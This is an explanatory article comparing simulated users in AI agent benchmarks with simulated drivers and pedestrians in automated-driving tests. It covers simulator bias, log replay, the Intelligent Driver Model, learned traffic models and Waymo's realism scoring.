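# Simulated Users and Counterpart Agents in AI Agent Tests, Compared with Road-User Models in Driving Simulation

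## Why driving tests and agent tests need simulated people

Simulated people are models that stand in for humans when developers test an automated system. A driving system can cover long distances in a virtual city among modelled drivers, cyclists and pedestrians before it encounters real ones. An AI agent (a language model that can act through tools, such as a shop's order database) can hold thousands of practice conversations with a second language model that plays the customer. The driving system or agent being tested is called the *system under test*. Both kinds of test aim to estimate how that system will perform with real people without involving them in every trial. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the simulated people behave like real ones.

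Suppose an automated car approaches a crosswalk where a woman is waiting. If the car slows early, she will probably step out. If it holds its speed, she may wait, or start and then step back. Whether the car handles the crossing well depends on how she responds to it. Similarly, suppose a man writes to an online shop's service agent to exchange a pair of shoes. When the agent asks for his order number, he may find it, mistype it, or complain that he already sent it. If the agent offers a refund instead, he may take it or insist on the exchange. Whether the order ends up in the right state depends on what both of them do.

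So each test needs a person who reacts, but real people are a poor fit for a test that developers want to run every week. *SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) points out that road testing with safety drivers is slow and expensive. Two versions of a driving system also never meet exactly the same situation on the road. Similarly, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) notes that recruiting users for every agent evaluation is costly and that the comparisons are hard to repeat.

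### Open loop, closed loop and log replay

The simplest substitute for a person is a recording of one, but how well it works depends on the kind of test. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) describes the options for testing a planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path. In an *open-loop* test, the planner receives the recorded scene at each moment and proposes a path, which the benchmark compares with what the human driver did. The proposal never moves the car, so a planner that would have drifted into the next lane starts the following moment from the human's position, with its error erased.

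In a *closed-loop* test, the proposal moves the car, and the next moment starts from wherever the car ended up. In a full closed loop, the system and the simulated road users also react to each other step by step. nuPlan also offers a partial version, called non-reactive closed loop, in which the car moves freely while everyone else moves as recorded, whatever the car does. Moving the other road users this way is called *log replay*.

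Log replay provides the most realistic traffic possible as long as the car under test repeats what the recorded driver did, as Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ReactSim-Bench*. But tests are meant to show what happens when the car does something else. If it brakes slightly earlier than the human did, the replayed car behind it keeps its recorded speed and drives into it. Bergamini and colleagues call this growing mismatch simulation drift.

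Zhang and colleagues took 2,636 recorded scenes and gave the car a new path in each, chosen to provoke a conflict. The new paths were physically feasible and stayed on drivable ground, and the selection rules required that other drivers could avoid the conflict by behaving reasonably. When the surrounding traffic just repeated its recorded movements, the car collided with somebody in 83.46% of the scenes and came within half a second of a collision in 98.14%. These figures are not the failure rate of replay in ordinary testing, but they show that replay can produce a crash when the car takes a different, drivable path.

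Replay can also hide a fault, which is harder to notice than a false crash. Bergamini and colleagues tested one planner twice, first in replayed traffic and then among vehicles that a neural network steered in response to events. Rear collisions fell from 60 under replay to 2 with reactive traffic. Some of the 60 were artefacts of the kind just described, but others were genuine, because the planner had failed to set off at a green light and the car behind ran into it. "Passiveness" errors, where the car fails to get going, rose from 32 to 124, which is more than the drop in rear collisions could explain. The planner had learned to wait for neighbouring cars to move before moving itself. Replay hid this fault because the neighbouring cars always set off as they had in the recording, whereas reactive cars sometimes stood still and the planner waited with them.

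The figure of 124 needs some care, though, because the simulated traffic may have caused part of the standstill. The reactive traffic came from a model trained by imitation, much like the planner, and the researchers confirmed that it had the same tendency to wait. Real drivers eventually go when the light turns green. The fault is real, but how often it would occur on a street is unknown.

A *road-user model* is any model that moves a simulated driver, cyclist or pedestrian, and it should at least react to the car being tested. Many simulators use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a following car's acceleration from its speed, its gap and its closing speed. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) judges replayed road users far too aggressive, because they never give way, and IDM drivers too accommodating. In reactive tests, often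 only some of the road users react. In the later account of nuPlan by Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), *Towards learning-based planning*, the cars in reactive mode follow the IDM, but pedestrians and cyclists still follow the log and so do not react to the car being tested. The designers considered their behaviour "often uncooperative and thus hard to model".

### Recorded conversations

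Transcripts, like traffic logs, fail as tests of a new system because the people recorded in them can't react to it. The recorded customer answers a question that the new agent never asked, or thanks it for a refund it never offered. *Static* evaluation fixes the conversation history in advance. In *interactive* evaluation, as *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) defines it, the probability distribution of the user's next message depends on the history so far and on the system's latest reply. A test is interactive only if what the system encounters next depends on what it did before; having many turns is not enough, as *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) emphasizes.

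Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, measured how frozen transcripts distort test results. Their benchmark tests whether a model keeps track of a user whose requirements shift. In one scenario, a beginner's stock spreadsheet grows, request by request, into a company-wide system, and the user then asks for a timetable of a couple of months, which the model should refuse. The researchers picked pairs of models where one had passed a scenario and the other had failed it, each in its own live conversation with the simulated user. They then gave each model the frozen user messages from the other's conversation. Failing models now passed in 45.8% of cases, and passing models now failed in 54.2%. When a model received frozen messages from its own earlier run, only 3.6% of verdicts changed.

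So the user's messages in a conversation evidently depend a good deal on the agent's replies. This dependence is almost invisible in the overall pass rate, which on 200 matched cases was 35.0% with frozen user messages and 36.5% with a reactive simulated user. The live conversations in this experiment were also simulated, so the experiment shows that a transcript is tied to the model that produced it, but not whether the reactive user resembled a person.

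A replacement for the recorded user is harder to specify in agent tests than a replacement for recorded traffic is in driving tests. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues note that a recorded session does not determine the right user reply to a different agent. The simulated user has to keep the original user's goal and constraints while responding to work the original user never saw.

### The parts a simulated person plays

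In agent tests, the simulated person is usually a *user simulator*, a language model that developers instruct or train to play the human whom the agent serves. A *counterpart agent* plays another party with its own aims, such as a colleague, a seller or a negotiator. The difference affects what counts as an error. A simulated customer who helps the agent may be unrealistic but still wants the same result, whereas a simulated seller who helps the buyer's agent get a low price is failing to play the role. Road-user models are somewhat closer to counterparts, since drivers have their own destinations and no interest in whether the automated car passes its test.

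User simulators may also rate the agent afterwards, which road-user models never do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this role from producing the user's turns. A simulated customer may do both, holding the conversation and then filling in the satisfaction survey. In driving simulation, the benchmark computes the car's score from collisions, progress and traffic rules.

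A simulated customer can fail separately at its two jobs, talking with the agent and judging it. If the customer is too cooperative, the agent completes more tasks than it would with people. If the customer judges too generously, the agent gets a higher score for the same conversation. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, scores the agent mainly on the final state of a database, so an overly cooperative customer can raise the success rate but generous judging cannot. Both errors can raise the score in a benchmark that bases it on the simulated user's opinion.

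### True score, measured score and simulator bias

All of this fits a simple measurement model. Take a system A and a fixed set of tasks, and let each trial count 1 for success and 0 for failure. The *true score* T(A) is A's expected success over real people. The *measured score* M(A) is the same expectation over simulated people. *Simulator bias* is the difference:

b(A) = M(A) − T(A)

A positive bias means that the simulation overstates how well the system performs. Running more simulated trials brings the observed success rate closer to M(A) but does not change b(A). A narrow error bar around a simulated result is therefore not evidence that the result holds for people.

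Swapping in a different simulator is a more useful check, but a limited one. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) separates robustness (whether results stay the same when another language model plays the user) from validity (whether they predict results with real users). Only a comparison with people can establish validity, because several simulators may agree when they share an error. *Wrong Together* (2026) examines this possibility for simulated survey populations.

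T(A) also depends on which people use the agent. Seshadri and colleagues found that the same agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, so a single simulator cannot be unbiased for both groups unless it models the difference. A simulator's overall bias can also be near zero because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. In the same study, tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

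Often the developer wants to know which of two systems is better, and does not much care about the exact level of either. Subtracting one measured score from the other gives:

M(A) − M(B) = [T(A) − T(B)] + [b(A) − b(B)]

Any bias that the two systems share cancels out when they are compared. If A is the better system, the simulation ranks B above A only when the bias in B's score exceeds the bias in A's score by more than A's true lead. The following invented example has two simulators, one lenient towards both systems and one lenient mostly towards B.

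| | Real people | Lenient simulator | Uneven simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 72% | 63% |
| System B | 54% | 66% | 66% |
| Average simulator bias | none | +12 points | +7.5 points |
| Better system | A | A | B |

Which simulator is better depends on the decision the test is used to make. The uneven simulator has the smaller average bias, but a company using it to choose between the two systems would choose the wrong one. The lenient simulator would lead to the right choice, but its scores would still mislead a company that had decided to release any system scoring above 70%.

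Robotics researchers also distinguish errors in level from errors in order, and report them separately. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), on surgical robots, measures error in level as the mean of simulated minus real success rates, which is the average bias in the table. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) proposes a measure of error in order. It weights each wrongly ordered pair by the true gap between the two systems, takes the largest such error for each system, and averages these over all systems. The lenient simulator scores 0 on this measure and the uneven one scores 6 points. The weighting is sensible because swapping two nearly equal systems does little harm.

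A simulator can favour one system over another. Log replay inherently favours a planner that brakes like the recorded driver, because a more cautious planner collects false rear collisions. In agent tests, suppose agent A asks before it acts and agent B guesses. A simulated customer who puts every detail into his first message makes B's guessing harmless, so he helps B more than A. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately created a blunter bias by instructing simulated users to excuse one chosen agent's errors and accept its imperfect work, which shifted the agents' scores and ranks. None of the three existing simulator checks they tried detected the favouritism. Because the bias was planted, this result does not show how common uneven bias is in practice, but it does suggest that the usual checks would miss it.

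Any simulated person should be tested on three questions, in this order: whether it behaves like real people, whether the system under test scores the same with it as with real people, and whether different systems rank in the same order with it as with real people. If it behaved exactly like real people with every system that one might test, the scores and rankings would match too. No simulator is close to that, and partial likeness establishes much less about scores and rankings than one would hope.

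*SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested whether simulated search-engine users that behave more like real users also rank search systems more accurately. It used a common test of likeness, which trains a classifier to tell simulated sessions from real ones. On one set of 1,257 real sessions, the simulator that was hardest to tell from real users reached a rank agreement of 0.778 with a trusted ordering of ten search systems, where 1 is perfect agreement. The simulator that was easiest to tell apart reached 0.956. Across 48 simulator runs on two datasets, likeness by this test had almost no correlation with ranking quality (0.09). The ten search systems were artificial and the trusted ordering came from relevance judgements, not from live users, so the numbers should not be carried over to cars or service agents. Click depth was a better predictor: simulators whose pattern of click depth was further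 from that of real users tended to rank the systems worse (a correlation of −0.43). This plausibly means that likeness matters most in the behaviour used to calculate the score, which for these search engines was clicking.

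## How simulated drivers and pedestrians are built

A road-user model needs a rule that turns the current traffic scene into a movement, and some evidence about how people move. In the older models, an engineer writes the rule and uses recordings only to set a few numbers in it. In most of the newer ones, a neural network learns the rule from the recordings, so the model depends on them much more.

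### Recordings of ordinary traffic

*Naturalistic data* are recordings of people behaving in ordinary conditions, outside an experiment. One way to collect them is to put sensors on a car. Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, used three recordings from the engineering company Robert Bosch. In each, a different driver followed other traffic along a one-lane road in Stuttgart during an afternoon peak hour in 1995, while a radar on the front of the car measured the distance to the car ahead and its relative speed. The recordings are detailed, but each lasts only 250 to 400 seconds.

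Sensors fixed at the road record everyone who passes. *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, 2000) used data from detectors that measure traffic flow and speed at fixed points on German freeways. Cameras overlooking a road can track each road user's whole path. NGSIM, a collection of such paths from the US Federal Highway Administration, supplied the data for *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016).

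The largest collections now come from automated cars, which record everyone around them as they drive. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, as Montali and colleagues describe it, contains 103,354 segments of 20 seconds, or about 574 hours. Waymo cuts these into overlapping windows of 9.1 seconds that give the position of each car, cyclist and pedestrian ten times per second. Software has reduced the sensor readings to boxes moving across a map. A model trained on the boxes can learn that a car braked late but not that the driver was looking at a phone. It also can't learn anything that takes minutes to develop, such as growing frustration in a queue.

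### The Intelligent Driver Model

The most common hand-written rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber and colleagues introduced to explain traffic jams. They gave the model only the measured flows and speeds at the two ends of a freeway section up to 13 km long, and it reproduced the congestion patterns in between, at least qualitatively. This is good evidence about traffic as a whole but much weaker evidence about any single driver, because all the simulated vehicles were identical.

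The IDM sets the acceleration of a following car with two formulas:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

The following table gives the meaning of each symbol and a value for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | current speed | 20 m/s |
| v₀ | speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 30 m/s |
| T | time headway the driver wants to the car ahead | 1.5 s |
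| s₀ | minimum gap, kept even at a standstill | 2 m |
| a | maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking | 1.5 m/s² |
| s | actual gap to the car ahead | 40 m |
| Δv | closing speed | 0, then 5 m/s |

Inside the square brackets, the 1 stands for full acceleration, and the other two terms subtract from it. The term (v/v₀)⁴ grows as the car approaches its desired speed and cancels the acceleration at that speed. At 20 m/s it is (20/30)⁴, or about 0.20. The last term compares s\*, the gap the driver wants, with the actual gap.

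Suppose first that both cars travel at 20 m/s. The closing-speed part of s\* is then zero, so the desired gap is 2 + 20 × 1.5 = 32 m. The actual gap is 40 m, and (32/40)² is 0.64. The acceleration is 1 − 0.20 − 0.64, or about +0.16 m/s². The car speeds up because it has slightly more room than it needs, and it settles about 36 m behind the leader.

If the car is instead closing on its leader at 5 m/s, with everything else the same, the closing-speed part becomes 20 × 5 / (2√1.5), or about 41 m, so the desired gap rises from 32 m to 73 m. The squared ratio is now (73/40)², or about 3.3, and the acceleration is 1 − 0.20 − 3.3, or about −2.5 m/s², which is firm braking, well above the "comfortable" 1.5. If the leader holds its speed, braking at about 0.3 m/s² would be enough to avoid a collision. The formula produces much harder braking because it also maintains a following distance.

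The same term handles emergencies. Suppose a car is approaching a standing obstacle fast and needs to brake at a steady rate k to stop in time. Treiber and colleagues show that the IDM then brakes at roughly k²/b, where b is the comfortable braking rate. This is gentler than k when k is below b and harsher when k is above b, so the car brings a dangerous approach back under control. They therefore describe the model as collision-free. This property is convenient for studying traffic jams but less so for testing an automated car, because some real drivers do run into the car ahead.

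### Fitting the formula to a driver

Calibrating a model means choosing its parameters so that it reproduces a recording as closely as possible. Kesting and Treiber placed a simulated car behind the recorded leader, with the same starting speed and gap as the recorded follower, and used the IDM to control it for the rest of the recording. They compared the simulated and recorded gaps throughout, and a search algorithm adjusted the five parameters until the mismatch stopped shrinking. They matched gaps because this also brings the average speeds into line, whereas a model fitted to speeds can let an error in distance build up.

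Here is the result for the three drivers, using the error measure that balances small and large gaps.

| Fitted value | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed (m/s) | 69.9 | 69.9 | 16.1 |
| Time headway (s) | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.30 |
| Minimum gap (m) | 2.33 | 2.82 | 1.52 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 1.23 | 0.98 | 1.56 |
| Comfortable braking (m/s²) | 3.20 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
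| Remaining error in the gap | 20.7% | 26.2% | 13.0% |

The search gave the first two drivers in Stuttgart a desired speed of 250 km/h, the highest value it was allowed, because they were stuck behind other cars for the whole recording and never showed what speed they would have chosen. Any desired speed between 60 and 250 km/h fitted almost equally well. Every model in this section has the same problem, because a recording can only determine the parts of a model that the recorded situations exercise. Hours of quiet car-following contain almost no information about what the driver would do in an emergency.

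The remaining errors ranged from 11% to 29% across two car-following models and three error measures. Kesting and Treiber applied each driver's parameters to the other recordings and concluded that much of the error came from the same driver behaving differently from one moment to the next, rather than from differences between drivers. Giving each driver a separate set of five parameters can't remove that part of the error, because the parameters stay fixed while the driver's behavior changes.

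### Too aggressive and too accommodating

The IDM also models only movement along a single lane, so a simulator has to add a separate rule for changing lanes (MOBIL is a common one) or keep its cars on fixed paths. It doesn't model inattention either, because the simulated driver always has the exact gap and closing speed. Adding a reaction time did not help Kesting and Treiber fit their recordings better, and they suggest that drivers make up for slow reactions by anticipating. That is plausible for an alert driver in a queue, but we can't infer much from it about one who has looked away.

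Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, judge that such rules capture traffic in aggregate but poorly reproduce the variation between individuals. Even if a simulator draws different parameters for each car, all the cars will still respond to a closing gap in the same orderly way.

This helps explain two opposite biases that Montali and colleagues describe: replayed road users are too aggressive, and IDM drivers are too accommodating. Suppose the car under test merges 15 m ahead of a simulated car, with both travelling at 20 m/s. With the parameters above, the IDM driver immediately brakes at about 3.7 m/s² to widen the gap. A replayed driver repeats what the recorded driver did, which in free-flowing traffic was probably to keep the same speed. If the test car merges at 15 m/s instead, the replayed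 car closes the 15 m gap in three seconds and hits it. The IDM driver now brakes at about 23 m/s², more than twice what tyres can deliver on a dry road, so a simulator has to cap the figure. Real drivers fall somewhere in between. Many would brake, some would close the gap to keep the other car out, and a few would notice too late.

The IDM gives way so readily that an aggressive driving system looks better in simulation than it is. Averaging the IDM with replay would not produce a realistic driver, because the result would still lack the range of responses found among real drivers.

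### Learning to drive from recordings

Learned models aim to capture that spread. The simplest approach is behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning. It cuts the recordings into N pairs of a situation sᵢ and the action aᵢ that the human took, and trains a network π to make the average mismatch small:

loss = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

For continuous actions such as steering, ℓ is typically the squared difference between the network's action and the human's. If half of the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the action with the smallest average squared error is to drive straight into it. Traffic models therefore usually assign probabilities to several possible movements and draw one at random.

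Many traffic models generate movement the way language models generate text. A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A next-token traffic model uses a vocabulary of short movements instead. For each road user, it assigns a probability to every possible next movement, based on the map and everyone's recent movements, and samples one. The simulator moves everyone, adds the new movements to the history, and repeats. Waymo's simulation challenge requires 80 such steps for eight seconds of traffic.

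*BehaviorGPT* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) addresses a problem with predicting motion one short step at a time, the way language models predict text. A car's motion barely changes in a tenth of a second, so a network can get a low training error by repeating the last movement, without learning anything about the junction ahead. BehaviorGPT instead predicts a *patch* of several steps, for example half a second or a full second, over which repeating the last movement works poorly. The drawback is slower reactions, because within a patch each road user plans independently of the others. A simulator can reduce the delay by carrying out only the first part of each patch before predicting again. With just 3 million parameters, the model won the 2024 round of Waymo's challenge.

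Diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, are trained by adding random noise to recorded paths and having a network learn to remove it. To create new traffic, the simulator starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until it has a plausible path for everyone. This process is well suited to generating all the road users jointly, and a developer can steer it, for example towards scenes where two paths nearly meet. In a closed loop, though, the simulator has to keep regenerating the paths as the car under test departs from what the model predicted. Zhou, Hu and colleagues prefer step-by-step models partly because movement unfolds in time and other generators need extra design work to account for that.

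### How errors build up over a rollout

All models that imitate recordings risk drifting once they run in a closed loop. They train only on recorded situations, but during a rollout (one complete run of a simulation from its starting state), the situations increasingly result from the model's own earlier outputs. If a simulated car ends up 20 cm too far left, that position is slightly unusual for the network, so its next prediction is slightly worse and moves the car to an even more unusual position. Human drivers constantly correct small errors like this, but the recordings contain few examples of drivers recovering from large ones.

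A model trained by imitation can also learn the wrong cause for an action. The planner of Bergamini and colleagues probably did this when it started moving in response to neighbouring cars instead of the green light.

One remedy, though an incomplete one, is to continue training in a closed loop, so that the model encounters its own mistakes. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested SMART, a next-token model that had received this extra training in addition to training on Waymo's full training set. When SMART drove one car among replayed road users, that car collided with something in 4.4% of scenes. When SMART controlled all the road users, the collision rate was 6.1%, even though its cars could now react to each other. One likely reason is that there were no longer any replayed drivers to keep the scene close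 to the recording.

### Self-play with a little human data

Cornelisse and colleagues started with *self-play*, in which copies of one network control all the road users and learn by trial and error from a reward. The network received +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Because the simulator generates the experience, training can cover situations that no recording contains, including those that follow from the network's own mistakes. But the reward doesn't require driving like a person, so the network could learn to drive on the wrong side of the road as long as its copies did the same.

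To prevent this, the researchers used human data in two steps:

1. They trained a small network by behaviour cloning on a sample of recorded driving, then froze it. They call this network the *anchor*.
2. They trained a new network by self-play, with a penalty whenever its probabilities for the next action differed from the anchor's.

The training objective was therefore:

loss = self-play loss + λ × D(anchor, new network)

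Here D measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty applies in the situations the new network gets into, as well as in recorded ones. The self-play covered 20 billion steps, equal to about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor.

The table gives the share of scenes with an at-fault collision when each model drove among replayed road users.

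| Recorded driving used | Self-play | Imitation (SMART) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | – |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 25.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| 52 days | – | 1.6% |

The anchor also changed how the cars drove. Trips took 64 steps on average with the anchor, compared with 38 without it, when the network hurried because arriving sooner gave a higher discounted reward. The anchored cars kept larger gaps and yielded more at junctions. About 23% of the unanchored network's at-fault collisions exceeded the 15 mph severity threshold, compared with 2% of the anchored network's.

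I think the result is impressive as a way to train a driver, but less conclusive as a way to simulate one.

 

The low collision rates were measured in encounters with replayed and IDM traffic, the two kinds of simulated driver with known biases, not people. The reward also penalizes every crash, so training tends to remove the lapses that make real drivers dangerous. SMART crashes more, yet scores higher on Waymo's measure of realism.

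### Pedestrians

Pedestrians are harder to model than drivers because no lane constrains them and they can stop, turn back or start running within a step. Most pedestrian models focus on crossing the road, especially *gap acceptance*, the decision about whether the gap before the next car is long enough to cross.

It might seem natural to base this decision on the car's time to arrival, but people also respond to its speed. Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic*, explain this by how fast the car appears to grow. For a car of width w at distance Z and speed v, the angle it fills in the pedestrian's view grows at this rate:

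looming rate = wv / (Z² + w²/4)

A car 1.95 m wide that is four seconds from a pedestrian is 33 m away at 30 km/h and 67 m away at 60 km/h. The angle it fills in the pedestrian's view grows by about 0.015 radians per second at the lower speed and half that at the higher speed. The faster car therefore looks less threatening, although it will arrive at the same moment, and experiments find that people accept such gaps more often in front of faster cars. A pedestrian model that uses only arrival time will not reproduce this dangerous habit.

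Tian and colleagues turn the looming rate into a probability of crossing with a logistic formula, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−V)). The score V depends on the logarithm of the looming rate, on whether the current gap looks at least as risky as the riskiest one the pedestrian has already refused, and on whether the next gap looks no riskier than the current one. A second formula randomly samples when the pedestrian steps out, which is usually sooner when the threat is greater. The researchers calibrated and validated the model on people in an immersive simulator with virtual traffic. The simulator gives precise control over speeds and gaps, but participants are in no danger of being hit, so the data are not naturalistic.

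In CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, a developer gives the default pedestrian a destination and a maximum speed. The pedestrian follows a path there, with some simple avoidance of nearby objects. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) describes this pedestrian as deterministic, with no model of the decision to cross.

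The researchers compared CARLA's default walker with COMMOTIONS, a cognitive model that simulates a pedestrian's perception, decisions and movement. Different parameter sets represent different individuals, and random variation in perception and decisions lets the same individual act differently on different occasions. The IDM lacks both kinds of variation. A car approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h and was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away when the pedestrian appeared. For each time, the researchers simulated five individuals four times each. The COMMOTIONS pedestrians crossed ahead of the car in about 10% of runs at 6 seconds and almost always at 18 seconds. The default walker showed no clear trend, and with CARLA's own car controller it often crossed first even at 6 seconds. Earlier studies of people also found that pedestrians cross first more often when the car is further away, but the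 times aren't comparable because the simulated pedestrians started 2 m back from the kerb.

### A pedestrian trained by trial and error

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, September 2026) describes a simulated pedestrian that learned to cross the road in CARLA by reinforcement learning rather than from recorded crossings. The researchers gave it human limitations and a reward. The idea is that hesitating and retreating are sensible responses to seeing poorly and moving slowly, so a model with the same limitations should learn to do both.

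The pedestrian receives information about at most two approaching vehicles per lane, within 70 m, and its distance estimates are noisy. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses to stop, walk, run or step back, and a change of movement takes effect after an average delay of about 0.35 seconds. It gains 40 points for reaching the other side and loses 120 if it is hit. There are smaller penalties for coming within 3 m of a vehicle, running, stepping back and the passage of time. Waiting a full minute loses 12 points. The researchers chose these numbers themselves and acknowledge that the resulting behaviour partly depends on them.

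They then checked for ten behaviours that earlier studies of pedestrians had reported. In 6,000 simulated crossings, hesitating, turning back and crossing lane by lane all became more common in denser traffic, as they do among people. The evidence for running was weak, with an odds ratio of 1.1 that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

The closest comparison between the model and people used a controlled experiment, published by Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues in 2025, that measured how often people accepted gaps at different arrival times and speeds, and when they started to cross in front of a braking car. Both the people and the model accepted more gaps when the car was further away in time, and more in front of faster cars at the same arrival time. Both also started earlier when the car approached slowly or stopped 8 m away instead of 4 m. The crossing times differed,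 which the researchers attribute partly to different starting positions and to less steady vehicle speeds in CARLA. The comparison therefore supports the direction of these effects but not their size, which often matters in tests of automated cars because half a second can separate a near miss from a collision.

The evidence for impatience is less convincing. The researchers presented the same gap repeatedly and found that the share of pedestrians who had crossed kept rising, but that share would rise even if the chance of accepting each gap never changed. It is also uncertain whether pedestrians grow impatient as they wait. Tian and colleagues cite studies in which pedestrians who wait are more cautious, and a review that found too little evidence for a simple link between waiting and risk-taking.

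Over 10,000 crossings, vehicles hit the new pedestrian 7.5% of the time, compared with 23.3% for CARLA's default walker. The researchers acknowledge that the lower rate is still above real-world rates. This is partly because they set vehicles not to yield to pedestrians during training, and the pedestrian has no information about traffic lights. After further training in slower, lighter traffic that yielded more, it ran and retreated less often. The model can therefore be adapted to local conditions, but it adapts to the behaviour of simulated cars, so a developer would still need recordings of local pedestrians to check whether it behaves like them.

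## How the realism of simulated road users is scored

To find out whether a simulated driver drives like a person, a developer has to compare it with recordings of people. The distance between where a simulated car and a recorded car end up after starting in the same place is a poor measure of realism. A recorded driver who turned left at a junction could just as easily have gone straight on, so a simulated driver who goes straight on may end up far from the recording and still be realistic. Counting collisions doesn't work either, because, as Montali and colleagues point out, a model can reach zero collisions by keeping everyone still.

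Researchers therefore look for *distributional realism*, which is agreement between the spread of simulated behaviour and the spread of recorded behaviour. One way to measure it is to pool a whole dataset. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation*, put recorded speeds into one histogram and simulated speeds into another, then compute a distance between the two that is zero when they match. They do the same for the gap to the nearest road user and for each road user's position and heading relative to the lane. Errors can cancel when data are pooled. If simulated cars drive too fast in some places and too slowly in others, the two histograms may still look alike. Montali and colleagues found that a dataset-wide comparison was not very sensitive. Their Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge compares simulated and recorded behaviour scene by scene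 instead.

### The task

For each scene, an entrant receives a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded movement. The entrant's model simulates the next eight seconds for everyone present at the end of those 1.1 seconds, up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians, including the automated car that made the recording. Because a scene can continue in many ways, the model does this 32 times. The entrant uploads the simulated positions and headings, and Waymo compares them with the real movements, which it keeps secret for the test scenes. Waymo scores 44,520 test scenes, so a complete entry contains about 1.4 million simulations.

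Two rules are meant to ensure that entries could work as simulators. The model has to run in a closed loop, reading the updated scene every tenth of a second. The part that moves the automated car has to be separate from the part that moves the other road users, so that a developer could replace the car's part with the driving system under test. Uploaded paths don't show whether an entrant followed these rules, so in 2023 Waymo checked by reading the entrants' own reports.

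### The probability of what really happened

Each scene has only one real continuation, so there is no recorded spread within a scene to compare with the 32 rollouts. The challenge instead measures how probable the real continuation was according to the model. Over thousands of scenes, a model can only do well on this if it often gives high probability to what people went on to do. The quantity that Montali and colleagues would ideally minimize is the negative log-likelihood:

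NLL = −(1/N) × Σ log q(recorded futureᵢ given recorded pastᵢ)

Here N is the number of scenes and q is the probability the model assigns. Nobody can compute this directly from an entry, because entrants submit only rollouts, not probabilities, and a future with dozens of road users and 80 time steps is too detailed for any rollout to reproduce exactly. The challenge therefore reduces each future to nine measures, such as speed, and builds a histogram of each from the 32 rollouts. If 20% of a car's simulated speeds at some moment fall in the same bin as its recorded speed, the recorded speed gets a probability of 0.2.

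For one road user and one measure, the challenge then combines the probabilities p from the T time steps at which the recording is valid:

m = exp[(1/T) × Σ log pₜ]

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the score for a scene as the ordinary average of m over the evaluated road users.

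The histogram ignores the timing of events within the eight seconds, so a simulated driver who brakes a second later than the recorded one may not get a lower score. Ignoring timing also means that even a perfect copy of the recording scores below 1. Suppose a recorded car waits at a light for four seconds and then travels at 5 m/s for four seconds. In thirty-two exact copies, half of all speeds fall in one bin and half in another, so every recorded speed gets a probability of 0.5, and the car scores 0.5.

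### Nine measures and a total

Four of the measures describe how a road user moves, three describe its relation to other road users, and two its relation to the road. Time to collision is the time until a road user would hit the one it is following if both kept their speeds. Collisions and road departures are yes-or-no measures for the whole eight seconds, and Montali and colleagues gave them double weight to promote safety. The published totals fit this formula:

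total = 0.09 × (sum of the seven other measures) + 0.18 × (collisions + road departures)

The table shows results under the 2023 rules for three cases: cars that keep their last speed and heading, the winning entry (MVTE), and exact copies of the recordings.

| Measure | Constant speed | MVTE | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.074 | 0.445 | 0.561 |
| Acceleration | 0.058 | 0.222 | 0.330 |
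| Turning speed | 0.019 | 0.535 | 0.563 |
| Turning acceleration | 0.035 | 0.481 | 0.489 |
| Distance to nearest road user | 0.208 | 0.383 | 0.485 |
| Collisions | 0.345 | 0.893 | 1.000 |
| Time to collision | 0.737 | 0.832 | 0.881 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.454 | 0.664 | 0.713 |
| Road departures | 0.455 | 0.908 | 1.000 |
| Total | 0.287 | 0.645 | 0.722 |

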